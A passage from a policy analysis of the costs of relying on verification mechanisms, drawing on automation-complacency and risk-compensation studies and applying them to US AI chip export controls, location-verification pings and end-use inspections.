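Studies of people working with AI show smaller and less consistent effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found no such fall. On 76 low-confidence questions that the AI got wrong, people with one form of AI help scored about 5 points higher than people without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

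In both cases people had an answer they could argue with. An official who reads a clean report has less to question, because she mostly learns that there is nothing to look into. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating an AI's silence as reassurance. The paper has no data on this habit, only a thought experiment about a hospital that makes radiologists record their own opinion before they see anything the AI has flagged. If the AI flags nothing, the radiologist has no prompt to look harder. When a missed tumour is found later, the hospital records it as the radiologist's mistake and doesn't learn that the AI contributed.

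An experiment with programmers comes closer to the situation of an official reading clean reports. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the final checks fail, or had a defect that the final checks missed. People readily caught the defects that caused visible failures, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code in generic ways that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user recalled that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it", but officials relying on a secretly broken mechanism would get no such warning until someone discovered the break.

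Outside the laboratory, people do delegate more to automated tools as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which new users let the agent act without asking for approval about 20% of the time and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks odd, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may be checking less often but more effectively, which is sensible with a tool whose failures are visible.

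Relying on an aid could also weaken people's ability to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and used it only on some days. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of examinations without the AI and 25.3% of those with it. Taken at face value, the doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points and the AI restored 2.9, so the loss was about twice the gain, an offset of about 200%.

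That is probably too harsh. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant once Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, and detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The centres also did nearly twice as many examinations in the later period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they were taking patients from the waiting list. The patients and workload may therefore have differed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

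*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% after. This may not conflict with the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

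If skills come back quickly, exposure time t will not be much longer than the time it takes to discover the break. But these doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies. An inspectorate that has let its experts go has to hire and train new ones, and neither study covers how long that takes.

### Driving faster behind a seat belt

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case for risk compensation in 1975. In the 1960s the US government had required safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman compared actual road deaths with an estimate of how many people would have died without these features. He recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that he and his assistant could find no benefit. On his account, drivers who felt safer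 drove more recklessly, and extra deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the car offset about 100% of the occupant lives saved. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman describes the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

The result depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, which nobody can observe. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* rejects his conclusion, citing data he had not considered. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model again on richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but far less than the devices' direct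 benefit. Neither Peltzman's result nor Garbacz's deserves much confidence, because the same model produced nearly opposite results on two sets of data.

Seat belt laws are a better test because US states adopted them at different times and belt use varied widely between states. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use in every US jurisdiction. If belts made drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise with belt use. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise, so their best estimate of the offset is about zero, although they could have missed a small one. They did find that belts saved significantly fewer lives than the government's road safety agency had assumed. A 2023 replication, recorded in FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that the stricter kind of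 belt law was associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

Other studies do find evidence of risk compensation. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests up to then had found some offsetting behaviour, but these tests used aggregate data, which makes it hard to separate individual drivers' behaviour from other influences on road deaths. Racing drivers seem to compensate fully. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

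The most likely reason for the difference is that racing drivers gain more from taking risks. Braking later can win them places, while driving faster to work saves only a few minutes. If that is right, states competing over AI are closer to the racing drivers, since a government that relaxes its export limits gets sales, and one that accepts a treaty may get a rival's signature. One study of one sport is weak evidence for this, but the seat belt results shouldn't reassure anyone about people who have much more to gain.

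### From individuals to governments

These studies observed individuals or crews of two, and none observed a government. A government agency differs from both in ways that could make it relax either less or more.

A government should certainly relax more slowly than the people in the simulator, who grew complacent in about 20 minutes. A ministry that wants fewer inspectors usually has to wait for the next budget, and the inspectors' managers will fight the cut. Governments also have rival offices, and an intelligence service whose funding depends on finding cheaters has good reason to doubt a system that never reports any. Adding a co-pilot made no difference in Skitka's study, but those co-pilots had no such motive and were busy with multiplication problems.

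Holding people accountable might help too, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots they would be accountable for their performance, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. An agency can't count on hiring only such people, and it can't make staff feel accountable just by telling them they are.

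Sceptics inside a government also need evidence. If the mechanism is secretly broken, they have only general arguments to set against a growing number of clean reports, and each year without a reported violation makes their work harder to fund. The programmers became vigilant again when the checks failed visibly, but a sceptical office can restore a government's vigilance only if it finds a failure.

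The effect can also be stronger outside the laboratory, because governments can gain from dropping other precautions. Skitka's students had little to gain by checking less, and those with the aid reported working as hard as those without it. A finance ministry that cuts inspections saves salaries, and a government that approves an export pleases the exporter. People who already wanted to do these things can cite the mechanism as a reason, whether or not they believe it works.

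If the rules count a clean report as compliance, an agency could relax its other precautions just as much when its staff doubt the report as when they believe it. A licensing officer has to act on the report even if she suspects it is false, and she is safe from blame because she followed the procedure. No experiment on attention or driving captures this, so the laboratory figures may understate how much agencies relax.

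Famous failures are a poor guide to how these pressures balance. States do seem to have relaxed other precautions behind technical safeguards, and Israel's barrier around Gaza is a well-known example. But such cases are famous because the safeguard failed, and people rarely write about states that had a safeguard and stayed alert.

### What the evidence allows for a

The attributable share a, the part of a relaxation that is due to the mechanism, is different from an offset. In Skitka's experiment a was 93%, since 2.26 of the 2.44 overlooked events would not have been overlooked without the aid. It was this high because the two groups differed only in whether they had the aid. Governments also cut inspections to save money, to please an ally or because a new minister dislikes them, and these other reasons lower a.

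One rough way to estimate *a* from the studies is to divide the vigilance people lost because of an aid alone by the total cut in the precaution. The table shows this calculation for the earlier example of a government that halves its inspections.

| Evidence | Loss of detection | a, if inspections fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen and colleagues, after AI was removed | none found | about 0 |
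| Budzyń and colleagues, unaided examinations | 21% | 0.42 |
| Skitka, events the aid didn't announce | 39% | 0.78 |

If the government cut its inspections by 80% instead, the last figure would fall to 0.49. The method treats a lapse of attention at a screen as if it were a staffing decision. It also attributes the whole Polish decline to AI, though some of it may be due to the change in patients.

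The studies are consistent with values of a from about 0 to 0.8. For a precaution that officials are free to keep or drop, 0.1 to 0.5 seems a reasonable working range. This range gives some weight to the seat belt and Norwegian results, and rests on the assumption that budgets and politics will cause much of any real cut in precautions. Where a law promises to relax precautions in return for clean reports, a could be close to 1, unless the government would have found another way to relax them. These estimates are judgments about institutions that the experiments did not cover, and better evidence could easily change them.

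The break-even probability depends heavily on where a falls in this range. If h × t is 100 and G and D keep their earlier values of 10 and 5, raising a from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the reliance loss from 10 to 50 and lowers the break-even probability from 67% to 18%. We can't determine from the experiments which end of the range is closer to the truth.

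## Looser chip export controls

A government that trusts chip reports may sell more chips abroad than it otherwise would. If a rival has secretly broken the mechanism, some of those chips could end up working for the rival. The argument that this leaves the government worse off than having no mechanism has four steps:

1. Supporters offer verification as a reason to export more chips.
2. Governments accept the offer and loosen their limits.
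3. Some of the extra chips reach the rival, while the reports stay clean.
4. Nobody can recall the chips when the break comes to light.

People clearly make the offer, but there is much less evidence that any government has accepted it. The size of the harm depends mostly on whether the extra chips go to third countries or directly to the rival.

### Chips in exchange for checks

An early version of the offer appeared in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues that the RAND think tank published in January 2024. Its subtitle refers to "Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" that would otherwise fall under 3A090 and 4A090, the entries in the US export control list for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The paper discusses two mechanisms that could limit what a buyer does with a chip, and a chip with such limits might not need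 the usual restrictions. In December 2024 another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, took up a similar idea and recommended conditional export licences, which would give chip companies a commercial reason to develop these features (CNAS, 2024).

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, also a think tank, sets out a far more detailed plan in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Under the rules in force when he wrote, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga expected smugglers to exploit this allowance, because anyone can set up a shell company online in a few days for a few thousand dollars. He would cut it to 200 chips in countries the United States trusts less or suspects of diversion, such as Malaysia, Singapore and India. Companies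 there could still buy up to 1,700 chips if the chip model had a "High Security" certificate from the government.

To earn the certificate, a chip would need protection that makes tampering difficult or leaves evidence of it. It would also need location verification, a way to slow the chip down sharply if someone moved it to a forbidden country, or both. The chip company would have to prove that these features worked, since the government lacks the staff to test them.

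The Institute for Progress proposes adding a second processor that checks how an AI chip is used, inside an enclosure that wipes the secrets stored inside and disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The institute says such chips would make it "feasible to export AI chips broadly", with detailed guarantees about their use. The hardware does not exist yet, and a three-year research programme costing about $30 million would produce only a prototype for industry to finish.

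These proposals come with warnings. Burga rules out selling certified chips to China or Russia because every mechanism carries some risk of circumvention, especially by a determined state. CNAS wrote in an earlier report (January 2024) that existing technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them against an adversary. EA Crux Project quotes the RAND paper as calling the mechanisms a complement to export controls, not a substitute for all of them. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote that paper, also warned in 2024 against advocating the mechanisms prematurely.

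A government that followed all this advice would avoid the worst outcome, in which it sells restricted chips directly to a rival that can remove the restrictions. But a minister under pressure from exporters can adopt the proposal and ignore the warnings.

Burga argues that his plan has little downside even if the certified chips turn out to be easy to cheat with, because companies could import no more than they can now. He is right if the alternative is today's limit of 1,700 chips per company, and his plan is safer than that. But it is riskier than a limit of 200 for everyone, because the certificate lets each company buy 1,500 more. A smuggler who wants 10,000 chips a year would need 50 shell companies under the lower limit, but only six if he could fake the location reports of certified chips.

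### What governments have done so far

The United States has traded looser export rules for technical safeguards before. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, exempted sensitive data from the normal restrictions if its owner encrypted it to a strict standard. The government later added the same exemption to its arms export rules. Burga also describes a case involving AI chips, in which BIS offered special authorisations to data centre operators who could verify that their chips had not left the intended country. BIS named ping-based verification as one acceptable method. This is the clearest sign that officials will accept such a trade, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the wider rule that contained these authorisations.

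#### The January 2026 rule

A more important relaxation followed in January 2026, when the United States made it easier to sell powerful AI chips to China itself. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, provided the exporter meets nine conditions.

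| What the exporter must show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| How many of the chips it has shipped in the US, and their specifications | Exporter's records |
| US customers will face no delays, and no factory capacity will be diverted from them | Exporter's records |
| Sales to China and Macau are at most 50% of US sales, measured in processing power | Exporter's records |
| No military, weapons or blacklisted users | Exporter's confirmation |
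| The buyer screens its customers | Buyer's description |
| Who will use the chips remotely from China and seven other places | Buyer's list |
| Cloud providers will keep models trained on the chips from undisclosed users | Exporter's check, through the buyer if necessary |
| The site is physically secure | Exporter's description |
| The chips perform as described | Independent US laboratory |

Only the laboratory test involves examining the hardware. The test takes place in the United States before export and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch. None of the nine conditions requires a chip to report anything after it reaches China. BIS says it will check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, which could include chip reports, but the rule does not make any sale conditional on them.

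The government's stated reasons were commercial. President Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the change also coincided with higher US tariffs on chips of the same performance. None of this relaxation was therefore attributable to chip mechanisms.

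The decision counts against the argument in two ways. It shows that a government can loosen its limits without trusting any chip report. It also means that some chips would go to China even without a mechanism, so a broken check on those chips does no extra harm. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the analyst Sam Winter-Levy argues that location verification makes sense only while Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips, a context that he says "may not exist for much longer".

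BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to export chips more powerful than the H200 class to China. If a vendor claimed that such a chip could limit its own use, that claim could give officials a reason to approve the sale. A government that relied mostly on paperwork to approve H200 sales might accept the claim too easily. The H200 decision alone isn't enough to show how officials would respond.

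Permission to sell also doesn't guarantee sales. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed China was rejecting the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* still expects the policy to make more high-end chips available to China, and considers the new conditions hard to enforce.

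#### The Chip Security Act

Early supporters of the Chip Security Act linked its checks to larger sales. Senator Tom Cotton's version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), opened with a statement of Congress's views, including that better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and let more partner countries receive larger shipments.

The House version passed its committee 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The revised text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no longer contains Cotton's statement and would not automatically raise the number of chips any country may buy. The Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, a way of verifying that exported chips had not been illegally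 diverted to countries such as China. This could be ping-based verification, on-site audits, signed statements from a trusted company, or another method the department considered adequate. The Congressional Budget Office's analysis of the House bill (CBO 2026) describes much the same options, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses ways of checking location.

The June text keeps a weaker link to looser limits. The Commerce Department would have to report to Congress any recommendations for more flexibility over which countries can receive chips with the mechanisms. In Cotton's version, these recommendations were due two years after enactment, when the mechanisms would have been in use for some time. In the June text, the first set is due 210 days after enactment, about five months before exported chips must have a mechanism. An estimate of what it would cost to defeat such mechanisms on a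 large scale isn't due until two years after enactment, so Congress could receive a recommendation to allow more chip sales long before it received the estimate.

The department might recommend nothing, and Congress or the president could ignore any recommendations it made. The text also lets the department waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much, so commercial pressure could lead it to drop the checks.

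By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A month later, senators were considering three chip-security bills for their version, including the Chip Security Act. Rehman expected a final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

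The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. If the requirements are feasible, Congress is more likely to have reports to rely on soon, even though the requirements might not stop a state.

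#### The November 2026 rule

While Congress negotiated, BIS tightened the limits on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in overseas data centres, which the Institute for Security and Technology described as the easiest way around the limits on physical exports. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, November 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

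The rule offers mild reassurance that a government would not leave a limit too loose for long, because officials acted once a problem became a public scandal. But a secretly broken mechanism causes no scandal until someone discovers it, and a new licence requirement cannot undo the computing that Chinese companies have already rented.

### How many chips already reach China

Chips exported to third countries help a rival only if it can get hold of them, but smugglers already move a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought about 466,000 into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.09 million, which is close to the figure of more than 450,000 that Tavenner cites. Many of these chips were more powerful than the H100, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s (290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of all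 the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reached these figures in two ways. One starts with chips leaving legitimate suppliers. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted, equivalent to some 282,000 H100s. About half of them come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

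The other method starts with sales inside China, where journalists found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024, and that each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who smuggle in chips for themselves, which brought the estimate to about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate blends the results of both methods, giving more weight to the first.

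The two results are close, which is somewhat encouraging, but both depend on large guesses. The first assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. That rate was influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates offer less confirmation than they seem to. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents for both years. Epoch AI's model of sales inside China also borrows from CNAS, so the three partly share the same assumptions.

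None of these estimates shows what fraction of any *extra* exports would leak, but one alleged case gives a fraction for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. If the other 50,000 went to China, which nobody has proved, 37% of its imports leaked. Journalists looked into Megaspeed because it seemed suspicious, so a typical buyer presumably diverts much less.

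Smuggling might not grow in proportion to exports. If smugglers already find as many chips as they can sell, more supply in Malaysia or Singapore may only change where they get them. Smuggling also depends on demand. Epoch AI reports that more than $1 billion in chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the block.

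A secret break, however, makes diversion less risky. Normally a company that diverts its chips risks losing access to more. If it can make the missing chips appear to be in the right place, it can keep diverting chips without losing its reputation as a good customer. The leak rate from companies with clean reports could then rise well above today's, particularly if clean reports qualify them for larger shipments.

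### Why nobody can recall the chips

When a government discovers a break, it can stop further sales, but it can't make the rival return the chips it already has. Burga's plan would let officials withdraw a "High Security" certificate, which affects only later exports. As he points out, export controls don't make a smuggled chip any less useful.

The nearest thing to a recall would be a chip that stops working unless its operating licence is renewed. A January 2024 CNAS report described such a licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much as companies do with software. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would check for up-to-date authorisation and stop essential operations if it found none, so an attacker couldn't unlock the chip by defeating a single block.

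If a rival had faked location reports but the off-switch still worked, a government could let the permissions expire and recover much of what it had lost. But the same flaw may also defeat the off-switch, because an attacker who can extract the secret keys or replace the firmware might be able to forge the renewals as well as the reports. Until someone discovers the break, officials also have good reason to keep renewing the permissions, because the reports look clean.

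The off-switch design is for future chips, so it won't help with chips already abroad. A firmware version could be ready sooner, but would be more vulnerable to physical attack. The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily lead to off-switches sooner either, since the U.S. House amendment says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch".

The loss shrinks over time, because chips wear out and newer ones outperform them. But any AI model the rival trains on the chips can outlast them.

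### Two illustrations

Both illustrations assume the mechanism is secretly broken. Their figures are invented and measure the number of chips rather than the harm.

#### Illustration 1: more chips for third countries

Suppose the United States allows an extra 500,000 chips a year to go to third countries. One third of the increase is owing to trust in location reports, and commercial pressure and diplomacy would have produced the rest anyway. Buyers divert 10% of the extra chips to the rival, and the break stays secret for three years. The number of chips that reach the rival because of the mechanism is

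500,000 × 1/3 × 10% × 3 = 50,000.

For the reliance loss, the attributable share a is 1/3, the yearly harm h is 50,000 diverted chips, and the exposure time t is three years.

A leak of 50,000 chips would be serious, about as large as the one journalists suspect at Megaspeed. But it comes to less than 17,000 chips a year, or about 6% of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025. If the broken mechanism still prevents 6% of ordinary smuggling at the 2025 rate, it makes up for the leak.

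The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions. If *a* is between 0.1 and 0.5, the range suggested earlier for precautions that officials are free to drop, the loss is between 15,000 and 75,000 chips. If *a* stays at one third but the leak rate is 37%, the rate alleged at Megaspeed, the loss is about 184,000 chips, and the mechanism would have to prevent about 22% of ordinary smuggling to compensate. That is a lot to expect of a broken mechanism, but it's possible if only one smuggling network knows how to defeat it.

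#### Illustration 2: use-limited chips for the rival

Suppose instead that the United States sells one million chips directly to the rival. The chips can run finished AI models, but a built-in limit prevents them from training large new ones. The US government would not have approved the sale without this limit. The rival's government then finds a secret way to remove the limit while the chips continue to report permitted use, which makes all one million available for training.

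| | Third countries | Direct sale |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chips sold | 1,500,000 over three years | 1,000,000 |
| Share owing to the mechanism | one third | all |
| Share that the rival can misuse | 10% | all |
| Chips gained by the rival | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

The direct sale involves fewer chips in total but gives the rival 20 times as many, a million instead of 50,000. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, a million would have increased China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by about half, while 50,000 would have increased it by 2.5%. Sales on this scale are plausible, since the January 2026 rule allowed China to buy a million H200s once US customers had bought two million.

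The direct sale is much more dangerous mainly because the rival already has the chips. In the third-country case, a break only hides the diversion. Somebody still has to buy each shipment, move it across borders and sell it, which takes time and involves many people who could make a mistake or talk. When the chips are in the rival's own data centres, a method that works on one chip may work on all of them without any smuggling.

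Early discovery also helps much less when a break frees a million chips at once, because the break does most of its damage before anyone hears of it. In the third-country scheme, exposure after one year instead of three cuts the loss from 50,000 chips to about 17,000. Discovery is harder too. An inspector in Malaysia may find chips missing by counting them, but in Shanghai every chip would be in its place, so an inspector would need to know what each had been computing.

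A secret break is also more likely with the direct sale. The rival can study the chips in its own laboratories for as long as it likes, and a single success is worth a million chips. Burga's exclusion of China is therefore an important part of his plan, because it removes the case in which a false report would do the most harm.

The figure of one million assumes that the entire sale depends on the mechanism, which the H200 decision gives some reason to doubt. If only a third of the sale depended on the built-in limit, the loss would be about 333,000 chips, still nearly seven times as many as in the third-country case.

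Suppose the sale does depend on the mechanism, and that a broken limit has no residual benefit. By the break-even formula, if the chance of a secret break is 10%, the sale is worthwhile only if the gain from it when the limit works is worth at least as much to the United States as keeping 111,000 unrestricted chips from the rival. At 20%, the gain must equal the value of withholding 250,000 chips, and at 50%, all one million. That gain would include export earnings and perhaps the rival's continued dependence on American chips. At about $25,000 a chip, the price implied by Burga's figures, the sale would bring in $25 billion, most of which would go to the companies lobbying for it.

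## Fewer physical inspections and audits

The most direct way to catch a false location report is to send someone to look at the chips. An agency that trusts the reports has less reason to do so. If it stops looking, it misses some cheating that an inspector would have caught, and it loses one of its best chances to learn that the mechanism is broken.

### Who looks now

US officials call such a visit an end-use check. An official goes to the foreign company that bought a controlled item and checks whether it has passed the item to someone else. BIS runs these checks for the Commerce Department through export control officers posted abroad. After a failed or inconclusive check, BIS can put the company on a watch list, deny it export privileges or take criminal action. The State Department's parallel programme for arms exports, Blue Lantern, includes checks before licensing and before and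 after shipment. Less than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

BIS officers carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to the findings of a bill reproduced on congress.wiki. Those checks covered everything BIS controls, not just chips. BIS also processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, about 32 for every check. It had 11 officers abroad as of 2025, according to a summary of the bill on congress.wiki (2025). That is about 127 checks per officer a year, or one every two working days, and the officers also deal with foreign governments and advise companies.

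The quality of the checks is uneven too. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), on end-use checks for goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. Its summary, *Report Highlights*, describes weaknesses that undermine the transparency and accountability of BIS's oversight and makes six recommendations. BIS agreed with four of them.

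BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found that it has no long-term plan for how many people it needs. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes an April 2026 Bloomberg article on how staff shortages at BIS could slow AI chip exports. An understaffed office would welcome anything that let it make fewer inspection trips.

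### Fewer visits, or visits to the wrong places

False clean reports could lead an agency to cut its inspections. They could also do harm if the agency keeps all its inspectors but sends them only to companies with bad reports, because then nobody visits the companies whose clean reports are false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency oversees 1,000 foreign data centres and can visit 100 a year. Ordinary smugglers run 40 of the 1,000, and another 10 secretly work for a rival state that has learned to fake location reports. The mechanism gives a bad report to 95% of the ordinary smugglers' sites and 2% of all other sites, including the rival's. A visit always reveals any missing chips.

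Without a verification mechanism, the agency picks the 100 sites it visits each year at random. If it has a mechanism, it visits every site with a bad report, about 57 a year, and has about 43 visits left.

| What the agency does | Ordinary smugglers found | Rival's sites found |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism, 100 random visits | 4 | 1 |
| Visits bad reports, then 43 clean ones at random | 38 | 0.6 |
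| Visits bad reports, then visits the same sites again | 38 | 0.2 |
| Visits bad reports and cuts the other 43 visits | 38 | 0.2 |

In the last two rows, the agency finds far more smugglers than before, so its annual figures look excellent, but it finds a fifth as many of the rival's sites. The result is the same whether the agency cuts the spare visits or wastes them.

Outsiders are more likely to notice a cut in the number of checks than a change in which companies are checked. Congress now requires BIS to send it yearly reports related to end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). A fall from 1,400 checks to 800 would presumably prompt questions. If officers stopped visiting companies with clean reports but still made 1,400 checks, outsiders couldn't detect the change from the total.

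### Why pings look like a better buy

Officials can now cite research as a respectable reason to prefer pings to visits. In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a study of how to check where exported chips are. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner.

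The study compares five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification. To qualify, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. For example, the owner of a half-empty data centre could film somebody else's chips for a video inspection.

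CSET then compared the two qualifying methods, physical inspections and pings, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

A budget official who reads that result could easily conclude that the money for inspections should go to pings. The Chip Security Act would make this shift easier, since on-site audits are only one of the methods that would satisfy it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose their method, whereas Rehman reads it as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. CSET recommends that BIS let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, at least at first. Most companies would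 presumably choose pings, which are cheaper and don't require letting outsiders into the building. On-site audits could then become rare even if no official decided to give them up.

But the result depends on the ping being secure. If every smuggler could fake the ping, pings would find no diverted chips, however much was spent on them, and inspections would beat them by finding one. Inspections never beat pings in the study's 10 million scenarios, so those scenarios can't have included a complete break, unless inspectors found nothing either. They may well have included ordinary evasion, because Feldgoise expects smugglers to spend money getting around the checks and says that pings have "serious limitations". The study is therefore good evidence of what pings are worth while they mostly work, but officials can't use it to decide how many inspections to keep in case they don't.

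A complete break is plausible because attackers might extract the chips' keys. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small tests, their method recognised up to 100% of the GPUs it had seen before. If that held up at scale, a stolen key would no longer be enough to impersonate a chip, but after only small tests, the method is far from ready for governments to rely on.

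CSET's measure, diverted chips per dollar, also leaves out part of what an inspection is worth. An inspector who finds an empty rack at a site with clean reports has found a few hundred missing chips, and has also learned that other clean reports may be false, which no one could learn from a ping.

Feldgoise does want to keep inspections as a supplement to pings, especially for follow-on enforcement, meaning visits prompted by a suspicious report. That makes sense against ordinary smugglers, because a ping can raise the alarm but somebody still has to find out what happened. Such visits don't help much against a secret break. The third row of the table covers this case, where inspectors only follow up suspicious reports.

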